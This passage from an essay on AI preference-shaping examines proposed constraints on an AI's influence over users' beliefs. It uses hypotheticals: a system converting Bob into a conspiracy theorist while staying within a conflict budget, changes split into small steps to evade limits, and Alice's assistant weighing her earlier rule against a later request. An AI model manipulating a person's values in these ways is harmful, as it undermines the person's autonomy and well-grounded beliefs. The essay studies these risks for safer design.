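where $s_t$ now combines the state of the world with her beliefs, and $\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ is the most conflict the designer will allow. Because the limit applies to the whole path, the system can't evade it by dividing a large change into small steps, as the coffee seller did with Ana.

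This constraint can still favour the wrong path. Suppose that becoming a conspiracy theorist causes Bob one unit of conflict a week until he is fully convinced. If conflict isn't discounted and the total is limited to 5 units, a system could convert him in two weeks but not in twenty. The system could also leave him alone, which causes no conflict, but the constraint doesn't require that.

A further constraint, reflective endorsement, limits how dissatisfied the person may be when she looks back. Kanwal and Tran judge this by the preferences she has at the end, so influenced Bob, who is quite satisfied, passes this test as well. They also want to keep people's values well grounded in evidence and to protect people from manipulation. Any objection to influencing Bob would have to rest mostly on these two constraints, and the second would need a definition of manipulation that does not include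 all effective persuasion.

Kanwal and Tran describe their model as a sketch and a starting point, and they don't report an experiment with it. Researchers could test whether a system built this way causes less regret or fewer false beliefs than an ordinary one. Someone would still have to set the limits by deciding how much conflict or regret is acceptable, which such a test can't determine.

Requiring people to approve of the change both beforehand and afterwards would protect Bob, but would again leave Diana on the couch. One possible solution is to ask people in advance which kinds of change they would accept. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that people can evaluate changes from one reward function to another as well as the system's actions. In their example, Alice tells her AI assistant, for health reasons, to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and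 later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If she had said at the start that new medical advice would be a good reason to change the rule but a hungry evening would not, the assistant could follow her instructions in both cases. But it would still be giving the earlier Alice authority over the later one, who may have a reason that the earlier Alice did not foresee.
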